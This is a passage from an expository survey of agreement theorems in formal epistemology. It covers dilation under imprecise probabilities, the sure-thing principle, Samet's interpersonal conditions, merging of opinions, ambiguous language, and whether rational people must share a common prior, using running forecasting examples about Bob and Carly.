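If she instead treats the possible links between disease and address as equally likely, she in effect has a single prior, which rules out dilation. With no earlier patients to learn from, she stays at 1/3 whatever the address. If one earlier patient from the same neighbourhood had tuberculosis, she moves to 0.4. Grünwald and Halpern find that with so few earlier patients, she would do better in the worst case by ignoring addresses. With many, learning from them is almost as good as ignoring addresses in the worst case and much better in most other situations.

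When the set of priors is smaller or the stakes can vary with the information, the best policy depends on what kind of opponent the forecaster faces. Bob can safely ignore Dana's answer only if nobody uses it to decide which bets to offer him. Suppose θ is 0.1, and a seller who knows this offers Bob the heads ticket for 0.4 only after Dana has said "same". Heads then has a probability of 0.1, so if Bob ignores the answer and buys, he loses 0.3 on average. His wide interval would have led him to refuse. If the seller had to offer the ticket after either answer, Bob would lose 0.3 after "same" but gain 0.5 after "different", for an average gain of 0.1.

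### What counts as independent

Pedersen and Wheeler argue that the most striking examples of dilation depend on misdescribing which events are independent. They discuss a version of the coin example in which a second coin of unknown bias replaces the river. Roger White had used the example to argue against imprecise probabilities, asking how someone could learn about a fair coin from hearing that it matched a coin she knows nothing about. James Joyce replied that the announcement that the coins matched is highly relevant evidence and that the forecaster should accept the wide interval.

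In the river version, the coin is independent of the flood but not of Dana's answer. "Same" counts against heads if θ is below 0.5 and in favour if θ is above 0.5. The coin and the answer are independent only at θ = 0.5. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993 that dilation always has this structure. The priors that produce the bottom of the widened interval make the hypothesis and the answer negatively correlated, and those that produce the top make them positively correlated. If the two were independent under every prior, each posterior would equal its prior and the interval would not change.

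Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed exact conditions for when dilation occurs, but Nielsen and Stewart found counterexamples to them in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*. The counterexamples don't affect the simpler point that independence under every prior rules out dilation.

To reconcile White with Joyce, Pedersen and Wheeler use a weaker notion called epistemic irrelevance. An answer is irrelevant to a hypothesis in this sense if it leaves both ends of the interval unchanged. Irrelevance can hold in only one direction, so they suggest that the forecaster could treat the announcement as irrelevant to the fair coin, even though seeing the coin would widen her interval for the announcement.

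This can't be done with a single set of priors that also leaves θ open. The river floods exactly when Dana says "same" and the coin shows heads, or when she says "different" and it shows tails. If heads has a probability of 0.5 after both answers, then so does the flood. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore construct one set of joint distributions for the question about the coin and another for the question about the announcement. They say their aim is less to defend this as the correct model than to show that imprecise probabilities can accommodate it. The interval still widens for Bob, whose priors follow directly from what he knows about the coin and the river.

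They do consider dilation reasonable when the link between two events is unknown. In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first in an unknown way. The second toss might be certain to match the first or certain to differ from it. Learning either result then widens the interval for the other from exactly 0.5 to the full range from 0 to 1.

### Agreement by leaving evidence out

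Zhang and colleagues also state their results for "dilation-averse" forecasters, who ignore the answer to any question that would dilate the hypothesis but otherwise update every prior. If Bob were dilation-averse, he would ignore Dana and stay at 0.5 with Carly. Under the same assumptions about the priors, these forecasters reach full agreement, but they do so by leaving out evidence that one of them has. Caprio and Seidenfeld discuss a related policy of intentional forgetting, in which a forecaster who has already updated returns to her earlier interval.

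Bob can forecast 0.5 for now, but he should keep a note of Dana's answer in case he later learns something that makes it useful. Suppose he has heard "same" and later learns that the river flooded. He can then conclude that the coin landed heads. If he had forgotten Dana's answer, he would still forecast 0.5 after learning of the flood. Pedersen and Wheeler similarly oppose any blanket policy of accepting or rejecting dilating information, because knowing about a possible dependence can become useful later.

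## Qualitative verdicts and orderings

People often ask forecasters only for a verdict, such as which of two rivers is more likely to flood, rather than a probability or an interval of probabilities. Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently proved an agreement theorem for such verdicts. Instead of assuming a common prior, the theorem places a condition on the rule people use to get from information to a verdict. Krasucki credits Cave and Bacharach with the result for two people who exchange messages.

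### From probabilities to verdicts

Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree: A Survey*, retell a story of Bacharach's about two detectives who investigate the same murder separately. They went to the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusion from the same clues. The night before they must decide whom to arrest, they meet and tell each other their decisions but not their clues. If the decisions are then common knowledge, they will arrest the same person.

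What they learned at school is a rule D, which gives a verdict for every set of states except the empty one. D(E) is the verdict of someone who knows that the true state is in E and knows nothing more. The theorem assumes that the two people are *like-minded*, meaning that they use the same rule, and that the rule satisfies the *sure-thing principle*, which is the condition from Krasucki's two-person case:

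If D gives the same verdict in several cases that do not overlap, it also gives that verdict for the cases combined.

For example, if a detective would arrest the butler whether a bloodstain was of type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without sending the stain to the laboratory. The statistician Leonard Savage named this the sure-thing principle. Samet (2022) recounts Savage's own example in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*. A businessman would buy a property whether the Democrats or the Republicans won the next election, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

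The proof follows Aumann's but uses the principle where his uses averaging. Let M be the set of states that the ant can reach. Bob gives the same verdict in each of his cells in M, so by the principle that verdict is D(M). Carly's verdict is D(M) for the same reason.

Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the rule is "state your probability for A". Tarbush (2016) reports in *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* that Cave noted that expected values, and choices that maximise an expected value, also satisfy the principle.

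Like-minded people share standards as well as beliefs. If Bob calls an event "likely" when he gives it a probability of at least 0.5, and Carly requires at least 0.7, they can both give it 0.6, know that they agree on this, and still differ on whether to call it likely. Two farmers who accept the same forecast may also make different decisions because one has more cattle to lose.

### Testing common forecast summaries

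Forecasters often summarize a probability distribution as a verdict. If a forecaster knows only that one of two cases holds, her distribution is a weighted average of the distributions she would have in each case. Bonanno and Nehring therefore call such a summary *proper* if, whenever two distributions lead to the same verdict, every weighted average of them does too.

The verdict "more likely than not by 2030" passes this test because the average of probabilities above one half is also above one half. The opposite verdict passes too, because the average of probabilities that are at most one half is also at most one half.

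Averaging also preserves agreement about the most likely year. If 2030 is more probable than each other year in every case, it is more probable than each of them on average.

Averaging also preserves a unique median date that all the forecasters share. For example, 2030 is the unique median when the probability of an earlier date and the probability of a later one are both below one half. If both are below one half in every forecast, they are also below one half in the average. A similar argument works for the year by which the probability first reaches 10% or 90%.

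A ranking of rivers by their probability of flooding also passes, because the difference between two probabilities averages the same way a single probability does.

The verdict "I can date it to within five years" fails, as the message "I'm sure" did. Suppose a tunnel will open in 2028 if the rock is sound and in 2040 if it is not, and both are equally likely. Bob has seen the drilling samples and Carly has not. Bob can date the opening whatever the samples showed, and Carly cannot, so their opposite verdicts are common knowledge. Each verdict describes only how much the speaker knows, so they don't really disagree about the tunnel. The problem would disappear if Bob had to name the five years, because "It will almost certainly open between 2026 and 2030" is a judgment about the probability of one event, which passes.

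It can also be common knowledge that one forecaster rejects another's particular number, as an example of Bonanno and Nehring's shows. Applied to the tunnel, suppose it will open in either 2029 or 2031, with equal probability, and Bob knows which. Carly's expected date is 2030. Bob's is never 2030, so it is common knowledge that he rejects her figure. He would reject it as too late if the date is 2029 and too early if it is 2031, and the two corrections cancel out.

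Comparisons between median dates can fail even though each median passes separately. Suppose the opening dates of two bridges depend on whether the government survives:

| | Probability | North bridge opens | South bridge opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government survives | 0.6 | 2030 with probability 0.6, otherwise 2070 | 2031 |
| Government falls | 0.4 | 2050 | 2051 |

Bob knows whether the government will survive. Either way, his median date for the north bridge is a year earlier than his median for the south bridge. Carly doesn't know whether the government will survive. She gives the south bridge a probability of 0.6 of opening by 2031, so her median for it is 2031. She gives the north bridge a probability of only 0.36 of opening by 2030 and 0.76 of opening by 2050, so her median for it is 2050. It is common knowledge that Bob's median for the north bridge is earlier than his median for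 the south bridge, while Carly's is 19 years later.

Bob and Carly would agree that the north bridge will probably open first. Bob's probability for this is 0.6 or 1, and Carly's is 0.76.

### An association that reverses

Verdicts about whether two things are associated can fail in a similar way. Suppose Bob and Carly have the same records of 200 stretches of river, some of which the authorities dredged before a storm. The table gives the number that did not flood.

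| | Dredged | Not dredged |
|---|---|---|
| Hills | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Plain | 24 of 80 (30%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Someone picks one of the 200 stretches at random and tells Bob, but not Carly, whether it is in the hills or on the plain. Each then says whether dredging went with staying dry among the stretches that, as far as they know, could have been picked. Bob says yes, because dredged stretches stayed dry more often than undredged ones in both regions. Carly says no, because they stayed dry less often overall. Bob and Carly have the same prior and use the same rule, and their opposite verdicts are common knowledge. Exchanging verdicts doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Bob would say yes in either region, so Carly learns nothing from his answer.

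Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because the authorities dredged mostly on the plain, where stretches were more likely to flood anyway. The plain has a weight of 80% in the overall figure for dredged stretches but only 20% in the figure for undredged ones. The averaging step works only if both sides of the comparison use the same weights.

If Bob gave his percentages, Carly would learn the region and they would agree. They would also agree if the question were whether dredging this stretch would help, provided that dredging causes the differences within each region. Carly would then weight the two regions equally both with and without dredging. She would expect a 60% chance of staying dry with dredging and 50% without, so she would say yes too.

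### Information that nobody could have

In 1990, Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum objected that the theorem applies D to sets of states that could not be anyone's information. Bonanno and Nehring describe their counterexample, in which one of three suspects, A, B and C, is guilty. A detective who knows the culprit indicts that person. A detective who has cleared exactly one suspect arrests whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, and a detective who has cleared nobody arrests nobody.

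Columbo has cleared either B or C, and Maigret knows this but not which one. Either way, Columbo will arrest A, and Maigret will arrest nobody. Their decisions differ even though they follow the same rule and both decisions are common knowledge.

The rule violates the sure-thing principle, because a state must include what Columbo has learned as well as who is guilty. "A is guilty and Columbo has cleared B" and "A is guilty and Columbo has cleared C" are different states, so Columbo's two cells do not overlap. Both cells lead to the arrest of A, so the principle requires Maigret to arrest A too, but the rule does not. The rule seems to satisfy the principle if states include only who is guilty, because it never gives the same verdict for two sets of suspects that do not overlap, and the sets {A, B} and {A, C} share A.

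Moses and Nachum think this requirement makes no sense. To apply it, one has to ask what Columbo would do if he knew only what Maigret knows, which is that Columbo has cleared either B or C. Columbo could never be in that position, because he would know which one he had cleared.

Samet gives a general reason. In a partition model, someone who doesn't know a fact knows that she doesn't know it, and she loses that knowledge when she learns the fact. So what a person knows in one cell can never be just a part of what she knows in another. Like-mindedness raises a related problem, because D has to give Bob a verdict for each of Carly's cells. Tarbush reproduces Moses and Nachum's proof that a set of states can be a cell for both people only if it is common knowledge whenever it occurs.

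The objection matters less for verdicts that people calculate from probabilities. Suppose the three suspects are equally likely to be guilty and, if A is guilty, Columbo is equally likely to clear B or C. After clearing one of them, he might give A a probability of 1/2 because two suspects are left. It would then be common knowledge that he is at 1/2 and Maigret at 1/3, but Columbo would have made a mistake. If he cleared C, either A is guilty and he happened to clear C, which has a prior probability of 1/6, or B is guilty, which has a prior probability of 1/3. His posterior for A should be (1/6)/(1/2) = 1/3, the same as Maigret's. Clearing C is no evidence about A because he was never going to clear A.

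The detectives' rule has the same flaw, since it depends on which suspects remain but not on how Columbo cleared the others. With probabilities, the proof only requires P(A | M) to be a definite number, which it is even if no one could have exactly the information M.

Tarbush compares several ways to repair the theorem for other rules:

- Moses and Nachum separate the part of a person's information that is relevant to the decision from the rest and put their conditions on the relevant part. Tarbush objects that it isn't always obvious how to make this separation.
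- Aumann and Sergiu Hart restrict the theorem to decisions that depend only on facts, and not on what people know about each other's knowledge. This excludes many ordinary decisions.
- Tarbush adds imaginary states in which one person secretly knows less and everyone else's information is unchanged. For example, a woman takes an umbrella in strong sun and in heavy rain. In an added state she can't tell which it is, so "sun or rain" is now information that she could have. The price is that in such a state she doesn't realise how little she knows.

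### Following someone who knows more

Samet's own solution compares two people in the same state instead of one person in two states. In an earlier paper, *Agreeing to disagree: The non-probabilistic case* (2010), he replaced Savage's principle with an *interpersonal* one. If Carly knows Bob's verdict and knows that he is at least as knowledgeable as she is, she should reach the same verdict.

In Samet's version of the detective story, two detectives collect evidence together until one goes home and the other continues alone. If the detective who went home knows what his colleague has decided, he should decide the same, because he would have reached her conclusion if he had her evidence.

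By the same reasoning, Maigret should arrest A too, because he knows that Columbo has all the information he has and will arrest A. The alphabetical rule therefore violates the interpersonal principle, and showing this doesn't require anyone to imagine having impossible information.

This principle is not enough for an agreement theorem, because Bob and Carly may each know something the other doesn't, and then neither has to follow the other. Samet therefore adds a third detective whose only source is the television, and everyone knows that the other two are at least as well informed as he is. Samet requires that such a detective can always be given a verdict that satisfies the interpersonal principle.

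Suppose the third detective knows exactly what is common knowledge between Bob and Carly. If their verdicts are common knowledge, he knows both. He also knows that each of them knows at least as much as he does, so he must share both Bob's verdict and Carly's. The two verdicts are therefore the same.

The interpersonal principle is good advice only if both people are answering the same question. Carly knows that Bob can date the tunnel to within five years, but she can't truthfully say that she can too. She also shouldn't copy his "yes" about the river records, because dredged stretches did worse among the 200 she has to consider. Her "no" and his "yes" are both correct because they describe different sets of stretches.

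Samet's 2010 condition is sufficient for agreement but stronger than necessary. In 2022 he found a condition that is both necessary and sufficient, which he stated in terms of a person's *ken*, meaning everything that person knows. Suppose Carly would reach the same verdict with any of several kens. The differences between those kens are then irrelevant to the verdict, so if Bob knows exactly what the kens have in common, he should reach that verdict too. Samet proves that this requirement is equivalent to following the verdict of someone who knows more.

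He then extends the idea to cases in which neither person is better informed. Suppose one set of Bob's possible kens all lead him to a single verdict, and one set of Carly's all lead her to a single verdict. If the part common to all the kens in Bob's set is exactly the part common to all the kens in Carly's, the two verdicts must be the same. Nobody needs to have that common part as their own ken, so the objection about impossible information does not arise.

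Samet proves that this extended condition holds exactly when people cannot have common knowledge of different verdicts. The proof works even for people who sometimes fail to notice that they don't know something, as long as whatever they know is true and they know that they know it. But this equivalence gives no independent reason to accept that such common knowledge is impossible. Someone who thinks two sensible people could have common knowledge of different verdicts can reject the extended condition for that reason and still accept Savage's advice to the businessman.

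### Doing without probabilities

The judgments in the averaging step need not be numbers. Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, apply the step to people who describe a quantum system. Their information still comes in partitions, but each person assigns the system a density operator, the matrix that quantum theory uses in place of a probability distribution. Each event has a matrix, and when events do not overlap, the matrix for their union is the sum of their matrices. A person conditions on an event by dividing its matrix by that matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries.

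If Bob has the same density operator in every one of his cells in M, adding the cells' matrices and dividing by the total trace gives that operator again. The same is true of Carly, so if their density operators are common knowledge, the two operators are equal. Leifer and Duarte extend the result to a broad class of probability theories and conclude that it depends on the structure of common knowledge and the rule for conditioning.

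Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues (2023), in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, caution against assuming that the theorem holds for people who observe quantum phenomena, because classical probability does not apply there. Leifer and Duarte avoid part of this difficulty by keeping people's knowledge classical.

All these results require exact common knowledge. With probabilities, Neeman's bound of 1 − p also covers common p-belief, but it uses subtraction, which an ordering alone does not provide. Pacuit and Yang investigate how much arithmetic such a bound needs. They use Joseph Halpern's *plausibility measures*, whose values can come from any scale with a lowest and a highest value, and some pairs of values may have no order. Given an event E, E itself has the highest plausibility and an impossible event has the lowest. An event is at least as plausible as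 any event it contains, and only the part of an event inside E affects its plausibility.

Pacuit and Yang add an operation that works like addition:

- Adding a larger value gives a larger sum, so subtraction never has two different answers.
- For every value there is another that brings the sum up to the highest value.
- The plausibility of two events that do not overlap is the sum of their plausibilities.
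- If the plausibility of A lies between a and b in each of several cases that do not overlap, it also lies between a and b when one knows only that one of those cases holds.

The last property is the averaging step. When a and b are equal, it is the sure-thing principle for plausibilities. It is enough for agreement under exact common knowledge, but the bound for common belief requires more. Pacuit and Yang show that the bound holds for all partitions exactly when a simpler condition on events holds. The condition is that if two events F₁ and F₂ each have a plausibility of at least d given the other, then the plausibilities of A given F₁ and given F₂ differ by no more than the highest value minus d, whenever the difference exists. In Neeman's proof, F₁ and F₂ are the two sets that nearly coincide.

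They give two ways to satisfy this condition. One uses a kind of multiplication that preserves order, distributes over addition, and obeys the chain rule: if X lies inside Y and Y inside Z, the plausibility of X given Z is the plausibility of X given Y times the plausibility of Y given Z. This version also requires that values can be added in any order with the same result, and that people can learn any combination of events that is not completely implausible.

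The second way uses comparisons instead of multiplication. Suppose two events both lie inside the overlap of F₁ and F₂. If the first has some plausibility given F₁, and at least as much as it has given F₂, then the second must also be at least as plausible given F₁ as given F₂. It must also be possible to rank two people's beliefs by reliability, meaning the plausibility of an event given that the person believes it to the required degree.

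Each way covers cases that the other does not. In one of Pacuit and Yang's examples, which can be read as a forecast about where a storm will hit, a forecaster gives three towns probabilities of 0.26, 0.24 and 0.5. If she learns that the storm will hit one of the first two, she considers them equally likely. The chain rule would then require the product of 1/2 and 1/2 to be both 0.26 and 0.24, so no multiplication operation can satisfy it. Her judgments still satisfy the conditions on comparisons.

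According to Pacuit and Yang, their theorems cover conditional probabilities that remain defined even after an event of probability zero. They also cover lexicographic probabilities, which are ranked lists of distributions in which a later one matters only where the earlier ones leave a tie, and models in which people only order the states by plausibility. In a plausibility model, a person can believe whatever is true in all the most plausible states of her cell. This rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, because each of the most plausible states in a union of cells is also among the most plausible in its own cell.

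Pacuit and Yang report that the theorem typically fails or becomes trivial for models that do not meet their conditions. It fails for people who only sort states into "possible" and "impossible". Suppose there are three states, all possible. Bob can't tell the first from the second, Carly can't tell the second from the third, and A is true only in the first. In the second state, Bob says that A is possible and Carly says that it is impossible. Both consider the second state possible, which is the highest value on this scale, so their opposite verdicts are common belief to the highest degree. At that degree, the bound would allow no difference between their verdicts. Exact common knowledge would still make them agree, because both verdicts satisfy the sure-thing principle. The scale lacks the subtraction that the theorem needs, since "possible" plus "possible" and "possible" plus "impossible"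 both equal "possible".

The bound can also hold without limiting the disagreement. In another of Pacuit and Yang's examples, the forecasters use two priors and report a probability from each. The first prior gives three states probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the second gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Bob again can't tell the first state from the second, and Carly can't tell the second from the third. When the second state is the true one, Bob gives it a probability of 1/2 under both priors, while Carly gives it 1/4 under the first and 2/3 under the second. Bob's probability is higher than Carly's under the first prior but lower under the second, so neither pair of values ranks above the other, their difference does not exist, and the bound for pairs puts no limit on the disagreement. Neeman's bound still applies to each prior separately, and limits the gap to 3/4 under the first and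 1/2 under the second.

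## The same public evidence read in different ways

Two forecasters who have read the same survey and know nothing else have no private information to exchange. If they still disagree, stating their probabilities more exactly won't help, because they disagree about what the survey means.

Suppose Bob and Carly both give a flood before June a probability of 0.5, and a public survey then finds deep snow in the hills. Bob thinks deep snow is four times as likely in a year with a flood as in a year without one. Carly thinks it is half as likely, because she believes snow stays deep mainly in cold springs, when it melts slowly. Bayes' rule multiplies each person's odds by this ratio. Bob's odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80, and Carly's fall to 1:2, a probability of 0.33.

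They started with the same probability of a flood, but the agreement theorem requires more than that. It requires the same probability for every combination of flood and survey result. Bob's and Carly's priors could be these:

| | Bob | Carly |
|---|---|---|
| Flood, deep snow | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Flood, thin snow | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| No flood, deep snow | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| No flood, thin snow | 0.40 | 0.20 |

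Bob and Carly each give a flood a total probability of 0.5, but they divide it differently between deep and thin snow. Because the survey is public, M consists of the two deep-snow states for both people. Bob's probability of a flood given M is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, and Carly's is 0.15/0.45 ≈ 0.33.

If Bob and Carly never doubt their own interpretations of the snow, more surveys drive their forecasts further apart. Suppose surveys of five slopes all find deep snow, and each person treats the five results as independent, both in flood years and in other years. Bob would put the probability of a flood at 0.999 and Carly would put it at 0.03. But a reasonable forecaster would also use the data to learn how snow and floods are related, and one might expect this to bring their forecasts together eventually.

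### Merging of opinions

Leonard Savage held that a Bayesian who gives the truth a positive probability will eventually learn it if her observations are informative. Two such people who see the same observations should therefore end up agreeing, however different their priors. In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people give probability zero to exactly the same events and watch the same sequence of observations, they will come to make the same predictions of how often each kind of observation will occur in future.

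Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, point out that people can agree about future observations and still disagree about what causes them. In their model, two people see the same infinite sequence of signals and try to infer which of several hidden states is true. Each has a prior over the states and, for each state, a probability distribution over how often each signal will appear.

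A dam with a sensor can illustrate the model. Every hour the sensor gives a wet or dry reading that everyone sees, but nobody can inspect the dam itself. Suppose first that Bob and Carly are certain that 75% of readings are wet if the dam leaks and 25% are wet if it is sound. Each wet reading then triples the odds of a leak, and each dry reading divides them by three. If the dam leaks, wet readings will outnumber dry ones by a growing margin, and both people will become certain of the leak whatever odds they started with.

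If 600 of the first 1,000 readings are wet, the odds of a leak rise by a factor of 3²⁰⁰, even though a leaking dam would almost never produce so few wet readings. Bob and Carly would attribute the shortfall to chance and never ask whether they had misunderstood the sensor. Acemoglu and colleagues think that real people would begin to doubt their model. For example, inspectors who find radioactive residue at three sites in a country may suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they will suspect their instruments.

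### How a little doubt can prevent agreement

Suppose now that Bob and Carly each give a probability of 0.01 to the readings having nothing to do with the dam, in which case any share of wet readings is equally likely. Otherwise, Bob expects between 75.5% and 76.5% of readings to be wet if the dam leaks, and the same share to be dry if it is sound. Carly's range is 73.5% to 74.5%. Both start at 0.5 for a leak. If 76% of the readings turn out to be wet, their probabilities develop as follows:

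| Readings so far | Bob's probability of a leak | Carly's probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 1,000 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 10,000 | above 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 20,000 | above 0.99 | 0.50 |

A thousand readings are too few to distinguish a 74% share of wet readings from 76%, so Carly at first takes the wet readings as strong evidence of a leak. After 20,000 she can tell that the share is outside her range. She concludes that the sensor is not responding to the dam and returns to her original opinion about the leak. By then both forecasters expect the next reading to be wet with a probability of 0.76. Their predictions have merged, as Blackwell and Dubins' theorem requires, but they disagree more about the dam than they did at the start.

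Before the first reading, Bob is about 99% sure that the share of wet readings will fall in one of his ranges, in which case he will learn the truth and Carly won't. Carly is just as sure that it will fall in one of hers, in which case she will learn the truth and Bob won't. So both are almost certain that their probabilities for a leak will end up about 0.5 apart. Reducing the 0.01, the widths of the ranges and the distance between them doesn't close this gap, as long as the ranges remain separate. If Bob and Carly had started at 1/3 and 2/3 for a leak, they would end at least about 1/3 apart whatever the share turned out to be.

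Acemoglu and colleagues start from any model in which people are certain of the signal frequencies. They prove that one can always add an arbitrarily small amount of uncertainty that leaves each person nearly sure of learning the truth but also nearly sure of lasting disagreement. Bob can expect agreement only if he is confident that Carly will learn the truth too, and a small doubt about the signals can destroy that confidence. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people still nearly agree for a time, as in the middle of the table, and that this period can be longer when the uncertainty is smaller.

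Whether the disagreement returns depends on how people treat surprising frequencies. Suppose Bob expects 80% of readings to be wet if the dam leaks and 20% if it is sound, while Carly expects 60% and 40%. Both allow for some error in these figures. If 80% of the readings turn out to be wet, Bob is sure of a leak. Carly's estimate was too low by 20 points if the dam leaks and by 40 if it is sound. How strongly the result favours a leak for her depends on how much less likely she considers a 40-point error than a 20-point one.

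If Carly's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the larger error is about 400 times less likely than the smaller one, and she is nearly sure of a leak too. This ratio grows without limit as the standard deviation shrinks. But if doubling a large error only makes it four times less likely, she ends up giving a leak a probability of 0.8, however small her typical error is.

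In general, a little uncertainty doesn't prevent agreement if the probability of large errors falls exponentially, as in a normal distribution, but does prevent it if the probability falls like a power of the error's size, as in the Pareto and t-distributions. This result assumes that the two people expect somewhat different frequencies and that their likelihood ratios converge smoothly as the uncertainty shrinks. A t-distribution arises when someone believes that her errors are normally distributed but doesn't know their variance, so people who are unsure how accurate their own model is may well have beliefs of this kind.

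The lasting gap can still be small. If Bob had expected 76% and Carly 74%, with the same slow decline, they would end less than 0.002 apart. The 0.5 gap in the earlier example arose because Carly's probabilities dropped abruptly at the edge of a narrow range.

### One sentence, two events

Bob and Carly may also disagree because they take the same sentence to describe different events. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) models this by keeping the common prior and the partitions but letting the states in which a sentence is true differ from person to person.

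Their simplest example has only one state, so nobody is uncertain about anything. Suppose everyone knows that the river rose over its banks but stopped short of the houses. Bob calls this a flood and Carly doesn't, so he gives "the river flooded" a probability of 1 and she gives it 0. If each knows how the other uses the word, their different probabilities are common belief. If neither has noticed the difference, Bob thinks everyone believes that the river flooded, and Carly thinks everyone believes that it didn't. People who forecast "advanced AI" under different definitions can misunderstand each other in the same way.

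Halpern and Kets show that the possible disagreement shrinks as the two meanings get closer. Suppose Bob and Carly disagree about whether a sentence is true only in states whose total prior probability is at most ε, and the ant can reach every state. Then it cannot be common belief that one person's probability for the sentence is below b while the other's is above some number greater than b + ε.

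The proof again uses averaging: the prior probability of the event Bob has in mind is a weighted average of his probabilities across his cells, so if each of those is below b, the prior probability is too. Likewise, the prior probability of Carly's event must be above her lower bound, which is at least b + ε, so the two prior probabilities differ by more than ε. This is impossible, because the events differ only in states whose total probability is at most ε.

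For example, suppose the probability is 0.70 that the river stays within its banks, 0.18 that it covers only fields, and 0.12 that it reaches the houses. Without further information, Bob's probability of a flood is 0.30 and Carly's is 0.12. The gap of 0.18 is the probability that they would describe the outcome differently. If the ant can reach only some of the states, ε has to be measured as a share of the probability of those states, and it may then be larger.

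To agree, two people also need to know that they have received the same message. In another example from Halpern and Kets, Bob and Carly understand a message in the same way and share a prior on which three states are equally likely. Both receive the message in the first state, only Bob receives it in the second, and only Carly in the third. In the first state, Bob is certain that he received the message, but Carly's posterior probability that he did is one half.

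People with a common prior and a common language have identical posteriors if they commonly believe that everyone received the message. If the language is ambiguous and they know it, they still agree on the probability of each event, though they may disagree on the probability of a sentence.

A disagreement about meaning can always be redescribed as a difference in priors, but a difference in priors can't always be redescribed as a disagreement about meaning. Suppose Bob gives "the river will flood" a probability of 2/3 and Carly gives it 3/4, and neither has any private information. Dana knows what will happen, and Bob and Carly are both certain that the sentence is true exactly if Dana believes it. Whatever "flood" means to Dana, the states in which she believes the sentence are the same for everyone, so a common prior would give Bob and Carly the same probability. If forecasters agree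 on whose belief settles the question and still disagree without private information, the wording of the question cannot fully explain their disagreement.

### Evidence that makes nothing certain

In all these examples, people learn something definite, such as that a reading was wet, but sometimes evidence only makes a statement more likely. Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack, so the prior probability that it is the queen of hearts is 1/52. If Bob sees that the card is red, his probability rises to 1/26, and if Carly sees that it is a heart, hers rises to 1/13. By Aumann's theorem, those two probabilities cannot be common knowledge. But if Bob only glimpses the card in poor light, he may become 80% sure that it is red without being able to name anything he has learned about it for certain.

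The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Bob keeps his probabilities given each colour and changes only the weights of the colours:

P′(A) = P′(red) · P(A | red) + P′(black) · P(A | black).

His new probability for the queen of hearts is 0.8 × 1/26, or about 0.03. Jeffrey also co-wrote *A generalization of Aumann's agreement theorem* (Hild, Jeffrey and Risse, 1996).

Jeffrey's rule determines what follows from being 80% sure of red, but not whether the glimpse justified 80%, and agreement depends on whether it did. There is a set of states in which Bob would end up with the same new probabilities he has now. If the common prior, conditional on that set, assigns A the same probability that Bob now does, the set can serve as one of his cells in Aumann's proof. The averaging step then works as before, even though Bob has learned nothing definite about the card.

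Without this condition, two people with a common prior can have common knowledge of different probabilities. Suppose that in this light a card seems to have its true colour only 60% of the time, but Bob is always 80% sure of the colour he thinks he saw. Carly hasn't looked at the card, but she knows how the light and Bob's eyes work. Let A be the event that Bob is right about the colour. Bob gives A a probability of 0.8 whichever colour he thinks he saw, and Carly gives it 0.6.

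Two people who look at the same blurred satellite picture may be 80% and 60% sure that it shows standing water. If they update by Jeffrey's rule, that difference carries over into every forecast that depends on the water.

### Whether rational people must share a prior

Bob and Carly's disagreement over the snow survey would disappear if they started from the same prior. Economists often justify assuming a common prior by arguing that people with long shared experience will have learned to agree. Acemoglu and colleagues' results weaken that defence, since people may not learn from shared experience what their observations mean. The other defence is Harsanyi's view that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities.

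Robin Hanson has argued that people whose priors differ must also disagree about where those priors came from. Suppose Bob and Carly learned to interpret snow from different teachers, who were assigned by lottery. Bob accepts that the lottery had nothing to do with how rivers behave. If he had been assigned Carly's teacher, he would now read the survey as she does. Unless he has reason to think his own teacher was better, he has no reason to prefer his own reading, and neither does Carly. For both to keep their priors, they must disagree about which teacher was better.

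Tyler Cowen and Hanson applied this kind of reasoning to everyday disputes. They concluded that typical disagreements are not honest, because each person assumes without good grounds that she reasons better than the other. The argument is strongest when both people can see that their priors have arbitrary origins. It is weaker when Bob has to judge which teacher was better using what his own teacher taught him, because he then has no neutral way to compare them.

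Others have used the agreement theorem to argue against common priors. They reason that people with common priors could never disagree in public, but people who seem rational often do, so a theory that assumes common priors will miss something important about the world. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes a 1995 passage in which Morris called this perhaps the most compelling argument against the assumption.

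Lederman replies that public disagreement doesn't show that priors differ. Aumann's model assumes that people share a prior and that they have common knowledge of which prior it is. The idea that the same evidence justifies the same beliefs supports only the first assumption.

In Lederman's first example, there are six states, and the event is that the state's number is even. Bob learns whether the state is in {1,2}, {3,4} or {5,6}, and Carly learns whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}. In every state, Bob's prior makes the six states equally likely. Carly's prior does the same in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 it makes state 5 four times as likely as each of the others.

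Bob's probability for an even number is 1/2 in every state. Carly's is 1/3 in both {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge. If the true state is 1, they have the same prior and both apply Bayes' rule correctly, yet they disagree. Carly knows that their priors match, but she can't rule out state 3. In that state, Bob couldn't rule out state 4, where her prior would differ from his.

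Two people can have common knowledge that they share a prior and still have common knowledge that they disagree. In another of Lederman's examples, the two have the same prior as each other in every state, but that prior varies from state to state. It is common knowledge that one gives an event a probability of 2/3 and the other gives it 1/2.

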